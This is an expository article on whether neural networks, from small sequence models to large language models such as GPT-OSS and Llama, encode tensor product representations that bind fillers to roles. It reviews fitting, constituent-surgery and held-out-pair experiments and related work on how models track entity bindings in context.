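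Learned roles are a looser hypothesis than hand-made ones because they can depend on anything in the command. But when Soulos and colleagues gave each word a single role and fitted the TPR again, accuracy was still 92.44%. They also used the training commands to work out explicit rules for assigning the roles, and these rules predicted the roles in test commands equally well.

### Lists of letters

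The 2026 experiments by McCoy and colleagues cover more kinds of network. They used three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving, which takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The networks trained on 50,000 lists of one to six letters and had one of four designs:

- A feedforward network takes in the whole list at once.
- A recurrent network reads one letter at a time.
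- A standard transformer encodes the list as one vector per letter, and the decoder can use all of them.
- A bottleneck transformer is the same, except that the decoder can use only the vector at the first position, which therefore has to encode the whole list.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of design and task, with different random starting weights, and all of them learned their task almost perfectly. Two-sided roles fitted well in all 12 combinations. The lowest mean approximation accuracy was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reverse lists, and the other 11 means were above 0.99. Left-to-right roles generally fitted copying networks better than right-to-left roles did, and the opposite was true for reversing networks. For most interleaving networks, neither of these one-directional schemes was enough, as we would expect when the task involves working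 from both ends of the list.

A bag of words failed on all three tasks because a network that performs them correctly must encode order. In sorting, the order of the input doesn't matter. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same four designs to sort letters alphabetically, a bag of words fitted all of them at least reasonably well. Two-sided roles usually fitted somewhat better, so most of these networks still encoded some information about order. No scheme fitted all the sorting networks closely, and the best one for the standard transformers reached only 0.871.

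The number of adjustable parameters does not explain why some schemes did better. Neighbour roles need a separate vector for each of 27 × 27 = 729 combinations of neighbours, yet they did worse than the 21 two-sided roles in every copying, reversing and interleaving experiment. Neighbour roles can't distinguish some pairs of lists, but such pairs are very rare among random lists, so they could explain only a small part of the difference.

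The results for standard transformers are weaker evidence than the others. Each vector in a standard transformer needs to encode only one letter and its position, so a good fit does not show how the transformer would combine several letters in one vector. McCoy and colleagues designed the bottleneck transformer for this reason.

### Editing one constituent

Constituent surgery is a causal intervention that Soulos and colleagues introduced. It changes one part of an encoding by subtracting the vector for one filler-role pair and adding the vector for another. In the earlier two-letter code, for example, subtracting (2, 1) turns BA into AA. For a trained network, the corresponding prediction is

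$$E(\text{QMZ})-W(\text{Z}\otimes r_3)+W(\text{U}\otimes r_3)\approx E(\text{QMU})$$

where E is the network's own encoding and the other two vectors come from the fitted TPR. The edit changes every number in the encoding, because no particular unit represents the third letter.

McCoy and colleagues used two-sided roles to make such edits to the feedforward networks, recurrent networks and bottleneck transformers. They left out the standard transformers, where an edit would have replaced a whole vector instead of part of one. Nearly all the edits had the intended effect. For example, a network that reverses lists would produce D X W instead of C X W after an edit that replaced C with D. Soulos and colleagues likewise report that edits to their SCAN network changed its output as predicted.

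Surgery is a useful test alongside approximation accuracy because the edited encoding still contains whatever the fitted TPR missed. Suppose the network had also recorded the letter Z in some other way that its decoder relied on. Replacing the whole encoding with a fitted TPR would remove that second record and might not reveal the problem. After surgery, that record would remain, and the decoder might still produce Z.

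### Pairs missing from the fit

Neither test rules out an encoder that has an unrelated vector for each pair of letter and position, such as A in first position or A in second position, and encodes a list by adding the vectors for its pairs. A fitted TPR can reproduce these encodings, and surgery can replace one pair with another. But the encoder doesn't bind letters to positions, because it has no representation of A that it reuses across positions.

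McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem by building such an encoder, with a random vector for each pair, and training only a decoder to read it. DISCOVER fitted the encoder well. High approximation accuracy therefore cannot distinguish binding from an inventory, including in the earlier results on digits and SCAN.

They solve this by leaving some pairs out when fitting the TPR. The lists used for fitting never had A in first position, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth, or the same letters in the matching positions counted from the end. These lists did include A in other positions and other letters in first position. If the network binds letters to positions, the filler vector for A and the role vector for first position should combine into the right vector for the missing pair. If its pair vectors are unrelated, the vectors for the other pairs provide no information about the missing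 one.

Even without binding, a fit could sometimes get the right answer by elimination. Take the list A M C D Q W, where the pairs for A, C and D are missing. The fitted TPR can place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three positions. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a random arrangement is right one time in six. With n missing pairs, the baseline is

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

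This is 100% for one missing pair, 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four. A list with one missing pair therefore tests nothing, and the evidence comes from lists with several.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, average accuracy was well above the baseline for the larger numbers of missing pairs. Accuracy was close to perfect in every run for some combinations but varied a lot between runs for others. McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two encoders whose structure they knew. It succeeded on the one they had built as a TPR and failed completely on the one with random pair vectors.

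The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave, and its failure is hard to interpret. McCoy and colleagues had reserved B in second position and E in fifth for tuning the fitting procedure, and on lists with both of those missing pairs, the same design trained on the same task scored 100%. The fitting procedure can also cause failures. For the bottleneck transformer trained to interleave, accuracy with two missing pairs was 54%, barely above the baseline, but rose to 97% when they added a penalty that pushes the fit to use fewer dimensions. Success on this test is therefore good evidence of binding, but failure is only weak evidence against it.

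The networks had trained on all the pairs, including those left out of the fit. The test therefore shows that their encodings of familiar combinations are systematic, but not that they could handle unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues think this could explain why networks with compositional encodings often fail on new combinations. They compare the situation to a table that stores one vector per word. Training might arrange the vectors so that king − man + woman is close to queen, but if "queen" never occurred in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary. Similarly, a network could have well-organised encodings for the combinations it trained on and none for the rest, which is the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn expected.

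### Squares and colours on a game board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for similar structure in OthelloGPT, a network that had to learn the relevant objects on its own. The network is an eight-layer transformer trained only on move sequences from 20 million games of Othello, a two-player game played with discs on an 8 × 8 board. It predicts legal next moves almost perfectly, although its training data contain no boards.

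Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can recover the state of the board from its activations. Each of the 64 squares is empty, or holds a disc of the current player or the opponent, so these probes need 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues instead treated squares as roles and the three states, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe turns an activation into a small grid B and scores each combination of square s and colour c as

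$$r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

Like the linear probes, this probe was about 99% accurate, but it had 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85% accuracy.

But probe accuracy is again poor evidence of binding. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and colour. The vectors for different combinations were unrelated, yet the TPR probe was 99% accurate on these sums too.

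The square vectors that the probe learned are more informative. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random control. The network's activations therefore contain information about the board's layout that is shared across colours. This is evidence that the 192 directions are related, but it does not show that the network combines a square vector with a colour vector.

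Lee and colleagues also changed the colour of a square in B, translated the change back into the network's activations, and compared the moves the network then predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. There were almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, though they tried ten strengths for each change, which made success more likely. Edits based on the linear probes worked about as well. The experiment therefore shows that the network uses this information about the board, but it isn't evidence for a TPR over a list of directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board as a TPR. A more direct test would be to leave some combinations of square and colour out of the probe's training, as in the experiments with letters.

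### Why training might produce it

The comparison with sorting is the best evidence about causes. Networks of the same design encoded order in detail when their task required it, and in much less detail when it did not. Design also matters, since the tree-based networks in the earlier experiments were the ones that used tree positions. These results help explain which roles a network uses, but not why it binds fillers to roles.

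The need to handle new lists partly explains this structure. A network can't learn 321 million lists individually from 50,000 examples, so it needs a code with reusable parts. But a separate vector for each letter in each position would be enough, because each letter occurred in each position many times during training. The task didn't require the vector for A in first position to have anything in common with the vector for A in second position.

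The designs may favour binding, because all these networks start from the same vector for a letter wherever it occurs. The feedforward network's design almost guarantees the result. It puts the letter vectors side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, which already gives a linearly transformed TPR with a separate group of units for each position. McCoy and colleagues measured the encoding after only one further operation, which sets negative numbers to zero. The result is more surprising in the recurrent networks, because they transform their whole encoding again with every new letter, and nothing in that process ensures that an earlier letter will contribute a fixed vector to the sum.

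McCoy and colleagues leave open how the networks compute these encodings, usually without a tensor product operation, and how the structure develops during training. Repeating the test with missing pairs at intervals during training would help show how it develops. If binding were present almost from the start, the network's design would be the likely cause. If a network first had unrelated pair vectors and later replaced them with bound ones, something in training must favour binding even when the task does not require it.

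## Do large language models contain this structure?

Large language models appear to contain this structure, at least when their input follows a template. McCoy and colleagues used DISCOVER on seven open-weight language models and found that TPRs can replace many of their activations. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, the model they studied most closely, editing one part of a fitted structure usually changed the model's answer as the hypothesis predicted. The models' own vectors deviate from the fitted ones, though, and it isn't clear whether these deviations are noise or something the models use.

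### A sentence in a full stop

Unlike the small networks that reversed lists, a language model doesn't have to put a whole text into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose which vectors to analyse. They started with the full stop. In these models, an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. Earlier researchers had also found information about a sentence's truth and sentiment at punctuation marks.

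They tested Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. From each model they took the full-stop vectors of five layers, spread from the first to the last. Depending on the model, these vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Three kinds of text came before the full stop:

- lists of three to five different nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness", from a vocabulary of 300
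- simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 possible nouns and 16 possible verbs
- complex sentences with varying structures, including relative clauses, subordinate clauses and passives

DISCOVER needs a decoder, but no part of a language model turns a full-stop vector back into a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders. Each is a six-layer transformer that receives only the full-stop vector from one layer of one model and must reproduce the preceding text. On new examples, the decoders reproduced all the simple sentences, and typically more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. A single wrong word counted as a failure, so even the result for complex sentences means the vectors contain a lot of information about the words and their order.

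The next step was to fit TPRs to the full-stop vectors and give the vectors they produced to the same decoders, which had never trained on them. For simple sentences, with the roles subject, verb and object, the decoders again got every sentence right. This test is demanding in that the TPR has to build the vectors for all 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 possible sentences from b and just 176 vectors for filler-role pairs.

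For lists, two-sided positions did about as well as the models' own vectors. A scheme that uses the preceding word as each word's role did much worse, even though it has 301 roles instead of 12.

### Word order or syntax?

The perfect result for simple sentences provides little evidence about grammar, because the subject is always the second word and the object is always the fifth. "Subject" and "second word" therefore describe the same role. Complex sentences can separate the two, because an adjective or an introductory clause moves the subject.

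For these sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared two-sided positions with syntactic roles, which describe a word by its path through the sentence's grammatical tree. Two-sided positions fitted well in all seven models, and substantially better than syntactic roles. The full-stop vector therefore seems to encode mainly which word came where.

This result might have come from the decoders' task, which was to repeat the words in order. To check, McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead, and two-sided positions still did best. But a decoder can produce such an analysis even if the vector doesn't contain one, because it can recover the words in order and learn to parse them itself.

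Other activations may contain more grammar. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on sets of sentences in which the same person's role (agent or patient) and position (first or second) both vary, so that word order alone can't reveal who did what. Linear probes identified the role almost perfectly from the full activation, even for noun pairs absent from their training data, but did poorly on a small part of the activation that a proposed monitoring method uses. This is evidence that the activations contain information about agents and patients that is independent of word order. It doesn't show that the information has the form of a TPR, or that it is the main content of the full-stop vector.

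### Better than the original

For complex sentences, the decoders did better on the fitted vectors than on the real ones, often by a large margin. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, for example, a decoder was right 71% of the time on the real vectors and 96% of the time on the fitted ones. This is surprising because the decoders were trained only on the real vectors.

Averaging could explain why a decoder succeeds on the fitted vector for a string but fails on the network's actual vector. In the earlier two-letter code, BA has the vector (−1, 5.5) and CA has (1, 6.5). Suppose a network follows this code only roughly, and its actual vector for BA is (0.1, 6.2). A decoder that picks the nearest vector in the code will output CA. But DISCOVER estimates the contribution of B in first position from all the strings that begin with B, and the deviations in these strings mostly cancel. The fitted vector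 for BA is therefore close to (−1, 5.5), and the decoder outputs BA.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the full-stop vectors have a TPR structure that the language models realise imperfectly. In their view, the decoders learn to rely on this structure because it is central to the vectors, and the decoders make fewer mistakes when DISCOVER supplies an exact version of it. They see this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They do not commit to a particular limit, but their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size and the absence of noise.

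Limitivism conflicts with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network with real constituents simply implements a symbol system. It also conflicts with the opposite view, that symbols are a convenient but often misleading description that a good theory of networks could do without.

The scores of 71% and 96% can be interpreted in other ways, however. DISCOVER builds its vectors from the correct words and positions, which the experimenters supply, whereas the language model's own vector contains only the information the model has kept. If the model has lost the information about an adjective by the time it reaches the full stop, the fitted vector restores it. The improvement could then come from restoring lost information instead of making an imprecise structure exact.

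This can't be the whole explanation. If the real vectors did not differ consistently between "polite" as the second word and "polite" as the fifth, the fitted vectors would not differ either, and the decoder still could not tell the two positions apart. The structure must be present on average, even if many individual vectors depart from it.

The deviations might also be useful to the language model. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted TPRs to sentences of the form "the chef will see the linguist". The fit explained more than 90% of the variation in the activations of three models designed to produce sentence vectors. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, they report only that it explained more than 60%. They suggest that the fit was worse for the language models because nobody had optimised their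 full-stop vectors to represent sentences.

A substantial part of the variation may therefore remain unexplained even in very simple sentences. This remainder isn't random, because a language model computes practically the same activation each time it processes the same sentence. The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so whatever the fit misses must depend on how particular words combine, unless the fitted TPR was too small or too poorly trained to capture it. For example, the vector might partly reflect how likely a chef is to see a linguist. That information would hinder a decoder that only has to repeat the sentence, but it could help a language model predict what comes next. McCoy and colleagues also think departures from exact symbols may help networks deal with the less systematic parts of language.

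To decide between these readings, one could put the fitted full-stop vectors back into the language model and see whether its predictions improve. McCoy and colleagues did something similar in their second study, but with every token that varied between inputs.

### Replacing the input of GPT-OSS

The full-stop experiments show what a separately trained decoder can use, which may differ from what the language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks and replaced its activations with fitted ones. The table shows simplified examples.

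| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. |
| Code execution | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
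| Question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The actual inputs were harder. In the syllogism task, the model had to choose from four possible conclusions. The code defined two functions and two lists, so the model had to keep track of which name belonged to which function or list. Many of the sentences contained adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. Without any replacement, GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and it scored more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

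McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate TPR for each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They left the vectors for the instructions and worked examples unchanged, since these were the same for every input in a task. In every layer, they replaced the vectors of all later input tokens with the fitted ones. The model then generated its answer as usual, but information about the problem could reach the answer tokens only through attention to the fitted vectors.

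They compared several hypotheses about what each vector contains. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" might encode only that word, or also "the" and "spy". The roles might be positions in the text so far, or they might depend on the task, such as "subject noun" in a sentence or "second letter of list x" in a program. In all six tasks, the best fit was the hypothesis that each vector encodes its own token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles. Each role combines the position of the encoded word with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. "Spy" therefore has one role at "helped" (subject noun, encoded at the verb) and another at "poet" (subject noun, encoded at the object noun).

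GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with these fitted vectors as with its own activations. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The details that the fitted vectors leave out may still matter for other tasks. In the arithmetic example, the fitted vectors have constituents for the numbers and operators but none for the intermediate result −18. The model can therefore apparently work out the answer from the parts of the problem, although it may normally do some of the calculation earlier.

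The best role scheme had more roles than the alternatives in five of the six tasks, which might have given it an unfair advantage. In the syllogism task, though, it had 1,772 roles, fewer than the 1,956 for two-sided positions. In the code task, a scheme with only 99 task-specific roles also did slightly better than one with 1,329 two-sided positions. The number of roles therefore doesn't explain all the differences. But two-sided positions did almost as well as the best scheme in the three sentence tasks, so the fits alone are weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles there.

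If imprecise encoding of the input had caused many of GPT-OSS's mistakes, replacing its vectors with exact ones should have made it more accurate. But its score on syllogisms stayed within 2.36 points of 76%, so any improvement was small. The deviations from exact structure seem to matter little for these tasks, as we would expect if they are noise. But they might instead carry information about which combinations of words are likely, which would be of little use here because all six tasks have exact rules. Making the same replacement on ordinary text would be a better test.

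### Moving one adjective

Replacing whole vectors doesn't show whether GPT-OSS responds to their individual constituents. McCoy and colleagues tested this with constituent surgery, the same kind of edit they made to the small networks.

Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". The goal is to make the model respond as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The filler stays the same and only its role changes. Under the hypothesis, the vector at "tourists" contains the pair for "polite" as object adjective, seen from the object noun. The edit replaces it with the pair for "polite" as subject adjective:

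$$E' = E - W(\text{polite}\otimes r_{\text{object adj., object noun}}) + W(\text{polite}\otimes r_{\text{subject adj., object noun}})$$

The vector at the full stop needs a similar change, with roles that describe the position of "polite" relative to the full stop. In general, the edit changes every vector, in every layer, that should differ according to the hypothesis. If the edit succeeds in the present-tense task, the model outputs "The polite economists stop the tourists".

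Edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject in this task succeeded 98% of the time. The figure was 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses, even though moving these takes many changes at once. When a relative clause moves, its verb belongs to a different noun and has to change from singular to plural, from "who helps" to "who help". The edits therefore affected the grammar of the answer as well as its word order.

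Edits also worked in arithmetic and code. Replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time. Changing which function a program calls and moving a letter from one list to the other each worked 95% of the time. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the mean success rate was 90.3%, lower than the rate for most of the examples here.

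They also edited full-stop vectors, replacing one word in a list or one noun in a sentence. These edits succeeded almost as often as the decoders read unedited vectors correctly. But a separate decoder judged whether the edits succeeded, so only the edits to GPT-OSS show that a language model uses the structure.

When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the target token, replacing a filler still worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less often. They infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own position and spreads information about structure over many tokens. This would make sense if the model retrieves a word from its original position when repeating it, but uses the surrounding vectors to determine where it belongs. If so, the word "polite" could be found at one position, but finding out what it describes would require examining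 several.

Unlike the original transformer, which added position vectors to its activations, GPT-OSS uses position only when attention compares two tokens. The model must therefore have learned the role information that these edits changed.

### The same shift in two sentences

An edit that moves an adjective changes both its grammatical role and its position in the sequence of words. To find out which of these mattered, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as:

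- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth position to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase describing the subject to the direct object, and in the second from the direct object to a phrase describing that object. McCoy and colleagues derived one edit for each sentence and also tried each edit on the other sentence. If the edits worked only by changing word positions, they should have been interchangeable.

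The correct edit succeeded at least 94% of the time in every comparison. With prepositional phrases, as in the example, the wrong edit succeeded at most 7% of the time. Results with relative clauses were more mixed. The wrong edit almost always failed in some comparisons but succeeded in 38% to 61% of cases in others.

The effects of these edits on GPT-OSS therefore depend on more than word position. But wrong edits worked more often in relative clauses than they would if only grammatical roles mattered, which suggests that the model's activations mix information about position and grammatical role. This is compatible with the full-stop results, where word positions gave the better fit, because the two studies covered different tokens and tasks.

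### Combinations the fit had not seen

None of these results rules out the possibility that a model uses an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. As with the small networks, the way to test this is to leave some pairs out of the fit.

For full-stop vectors, McCoy and colleagues used five-word lists and two-clause sentences. They fitted the TPR without certain combinations of noun and position, then tested it on examples containing those combinations. In the middle layers of all seven models, accuracy was far above what a fit could achieve by elimination. In the first layer, it was sometimes at or below that baseline.

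Success depended on the penalty that pushes the fit to use fewer dimensions. McCoy and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using separate examples with five missing pairs and vectors from Gemma, Llama and OLMo. Accuracy on these examples was between 86% and 90% with the penalty, compared with zero without it and less than 1% by elimination.

There is a good reason for this sensitivity. If the filler and role vectors are large enough, the TPR can store a separate vector for every pair. The penalty makes it reuse the same filler and role vectors across pairs, which helps only if the language model's own vectors are related in this way.

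GPT-OSS also passed the test in five of its six tasks, failing only in arithmetic. In the examples used to choose the penalty, arithmetic accuracy with two missing pairs was 43%, below the 50% that elimination would give. This is possibly because the test removed a third of the non-zero digits from each position, which left much less data for the fit than the hundreds of nouns did. But the model may also represent numbers in a way that doesn't combine neatly with their positions. Replacing one number with another worked 98% of the time in the interventions, but those fits had trained on all the combinations, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

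### How far the results reach

All the inputs came from templates or small artificial grammars. Each word given to GPT-OSS was a single token, and a short program could do every task perfectly. Most ordinary language depends on idioms, hints and probable meanings as well as structure. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave partly systematic language to future work.

McCoy and colleagues also chose the fillers and roles themselves. This is reasonable for testing whether a model encodes a known structure, but it doesn't help much when nobody knows what structure to expect. For a conversation about someone's plans, for example, an analyst would first need to decide which people, actions and relations the model might represent. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned its own roles in a small network, but they did not use it on language models.

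The evidence also comes from only seven models, all small enough to run on a single GPU. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model uses the structure in just one of them, GPT-OSS, where the fitting took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time. No independent replication appears to exist as of late 2026, and the researchers released only part of their code with the paper.

They do not explain how transformers compute these vectors either. Attention could account for some of it. Each of the attention heads in a layer multiplies the vectors of earlier tokens by a matrix and adds them up with different weights. If xⱼ is the vector of the token at position j, V<sub>h</sub> is the matrix of head h and α<sub>hj</sub> is the weight it gives to that position, the heads together add

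$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_h \alpha_{hj}V_h\Big)x_j=\sum_j M_j x_j$$

to the vector at the full stop. If the weights depended only on position, Mⱼ would be a fixed matrix for each position, and this sum would be a linearly transformed TPR with words as fillers and positions as roles. This may be why the decoders could reproduce simple sentences perfectly even from the first layer.

In a real model, however, the attention weights also depend on the words, and each layer transforms the result further. The fits also sometimes failed at the first layer, where we would expect them to do best on missing pairs if attention alone were responsible. The task-specific roles in GPT-OSS need even more explanation, because the model has to identify a word as a subject, or as a member of list x, before it can bind the word to that role.

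## How else do language models track what goes with what?

A transformer keeps a vector for every token, and attention can go back to any of them, so the model can answer a question about a sentence without packing the sentence into one vector. Given the prompt "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo. Where does Bob live?", the model only has to get from "Bob" in the question to "Oslo" in the text. Experiments suggest that language models mark the two words as belonging together and look up the match when they reach the question. In longer texts, they combine several kinds of lookup. We can describe most of these mechanisms as binding fillers to roles, but that description is sometimes so loose that we learn little from it about how the model works.

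### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching tags, which they call binding IDs. In the example, this would work as follows:

1. The model adds a tag for "first pair" to the vectors at "Ann" and "Rome".
2. It adds a tag for "second pair" to the vectors at "Bob" and "Oslo".
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the city whose tag matches Bob's.

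The vectors at "Bob" and "Oslo" are then

$$f_E(\text{Bob})+b_E(2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(\text{Oslo})+b_A(2)$$

where f encodes the word and b is the tag. The tags for people and cities can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and prompts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. In one experiment, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at one country with those from another prompt, where a different country had the same place in the list. In the example, this would replace the activations at "Oslo" with those at "Lima" from "Cal lives in Cairo, Dee lives in Lima". The model then answered as if Bob lived in Lima, as expected if the activations at "Lima" included the tag for "second pair". When they replaced the activations at both the person and the country, the model answered correctly about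 the new person and did no better than guessing about the old one.

They also changed the apparent positions of the vectors. Like GPT-OSS, LLaMA uses position only when attention compares tokens, so a researcher can move a vector without changing its content. Exchanging the positions of the two people or the two countries hardly affected the answers. The model assigns the tags in order as it reads, but afterwards it relies on the tags rather than the positions.

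The best evidence comes from editing the tags directly. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should give each person the other's city. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, and exchanging the tags on the people had the same effect. But when they exchanged the tags on both people and countries, accuracy was at least 97%. If the edits had just damaged the activations, making both should have lowered accuracy more than making one. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

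Tags from one task often work in another. In prompts with three pairs, tags taken from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% by chance. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a model had to remember which letter stood for "Negative". When they copied the activations at the end of that word from a prompt with a different letter, the model's answers changed almost completely. The vector there seems to contain the letter itself, so no tag is necessary.

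### Two lookups in a row

Binding IDs don't explain how the model finds the matching tag. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, explains more of the process. It studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks the beliefs of characters in a story, which is a different question from what the model itself believes. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

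They found a pattern that they call a lookback. The model copies the same information to two places, and attention later uses the copies to connect them. Attention does this by comparing a query, which is a vector computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token. The larger their dot product, the more information it brings back from that token. With Bob and Oslo, the steps would be:

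1. The model marks Bob as the second person and Oslo as the second city.
2. It copies "second person" to the vector at "Oslo". This copy is the address.
3. It also copies "second person" to the end of the question, where it serves as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address, and attention brings back the mark "second city".
5. This mark becomes a new pointer, which brings back the word "Oslo" in a later layer.

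Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses would be useful because the story comes before the question that determines which information the model will need. With addresses, the model can leave each item where it is until a question requires it.

To test the idea, they wrote each story a second time with the two events in reverse order, so that beer was the second drink instead of the first. They then replaced the vector at "beer" in the original story with the one from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". The words of the original story stayed the same, but the model now answered that Carla's cup contained beer. If the vectors had encoded only the words, the answer wouldn't have changed. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

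However, these stories have only two characters and two objects. A mark that distinguishes first from second is enough for them but might not be for a longer list.

### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

- Positional: Bob is in the second clause, so retrieve the city in the second clause.
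- Lexical: retrieve the city from the clause that contains "Bob".
- Reflexive: follow a pointer to "Oslo" itself, which the model created in an earlier step.

The reflexive pointer helps the model answer "Who lives in Oslo?" "Oslo" comes after "Bob" in the text, and attention can't use later tokens, so the vector at "Bob" can't contain "Oslo". The model therefore can't find Bob by searching for a person whose vector contains "Oslo". An earlier step has to use "Oslo" to make a pointer to "Bob".

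All three methods normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the activation at the end of one prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into another. Here is their design with cities in place of food and drink:

- Original prompt: Ann lives in Rome, Bob in Oslo, Cal in Lima, Dee in Cairo. Where does Dee live?
- Other prompt: Bob lives in Rome, Ann in Lima, Cal in Oslo, Dee in Cairo. Where does Ann live?

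| What the transferred activation contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| "Second clause" | Oslo |
| "Ann" | Rome |
| A pointer to "Lima" | Lima |
| Nothing relevant | Cairo |

The answer "Lima" is ambiguous, because the activation might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore also used prompts whose answer did not occur in the original text. The model did not give that answer, but it did when they transferred the activation one layer later. Before that layer, the activation apparently contained a pointer, which had no target in the original text.

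They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional method worked well near the beginning and end. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from nearby clauses. The lexical method contributed most when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive method contributed most when the answer was the first.

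Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that scores each clause by combining a bell curve around the position with one spike for the lexical method and another for the reflexive method. For gemma-2-2b-it, the resulting probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 from giving every clause the same probability.

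This comparison makes position look less important than it is. The account that scored 0.44 puts all its probability on a single clause, so it does badly whenever the model picks a neighbouring clause. A bell curve without the other two methods scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The formula also predicts averages over many interventions, so 0.95 is not the proportion of individual answers it gets right.

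Tags that record order therefore seem to explain short lists well but long ones only partly. This matters for probes built on binding IDs, since Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs. Adding irrelevant sentences between the clauses made retrieval less reliable too. With 10,000 tokens of padding, positional information nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first clause, and the lexical method weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

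A text can also change a pairing, for example by adding that Bob moves to Rome. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced such updates to a small group of attention heads. The models they studied encoded the new pairing somewhat differently. In Gemma models, the information appeared in both the queries and the keys, while in Llama models it was mainly in the keys.

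### Storing position as size

All these methods rely on having a separate vector for each token, but a recurrent network has to keep everything in one vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol in every position and recorded the position by the size of the vector.

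Suppose Rome is (1, 0) and Oslo is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first item by 1 and the second by 0.1:

| Sequence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Oslo, Oslo | (0, 1.1) |
| Oslo, Rome | (0.1, 1) |
| Rome, Oslo | (1, 0.1) |
| Rome, Rome | (1.1, 0) |

The larger number identifies the first item. Subtracting that item's vector leaves a small vector that identifies the second. For example, (1, 0.1) − (1, 0) = (0, 0.1), which is a scaled-down version of the Oslo vector. But no linear probe can identify the second item directly. The four vectors lie on a straight line, and the second item alternates between Oslo and Rome along it, so no single threshold separates the two.

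In networks with 64 units, edits that rescaled a symbol's vector according to its position worked 87% of the time, while edits based on a separate set of directions for each position never worked. Probes failed to read the whole sequence at once but succeeded when they removed each symbol before reading the next.

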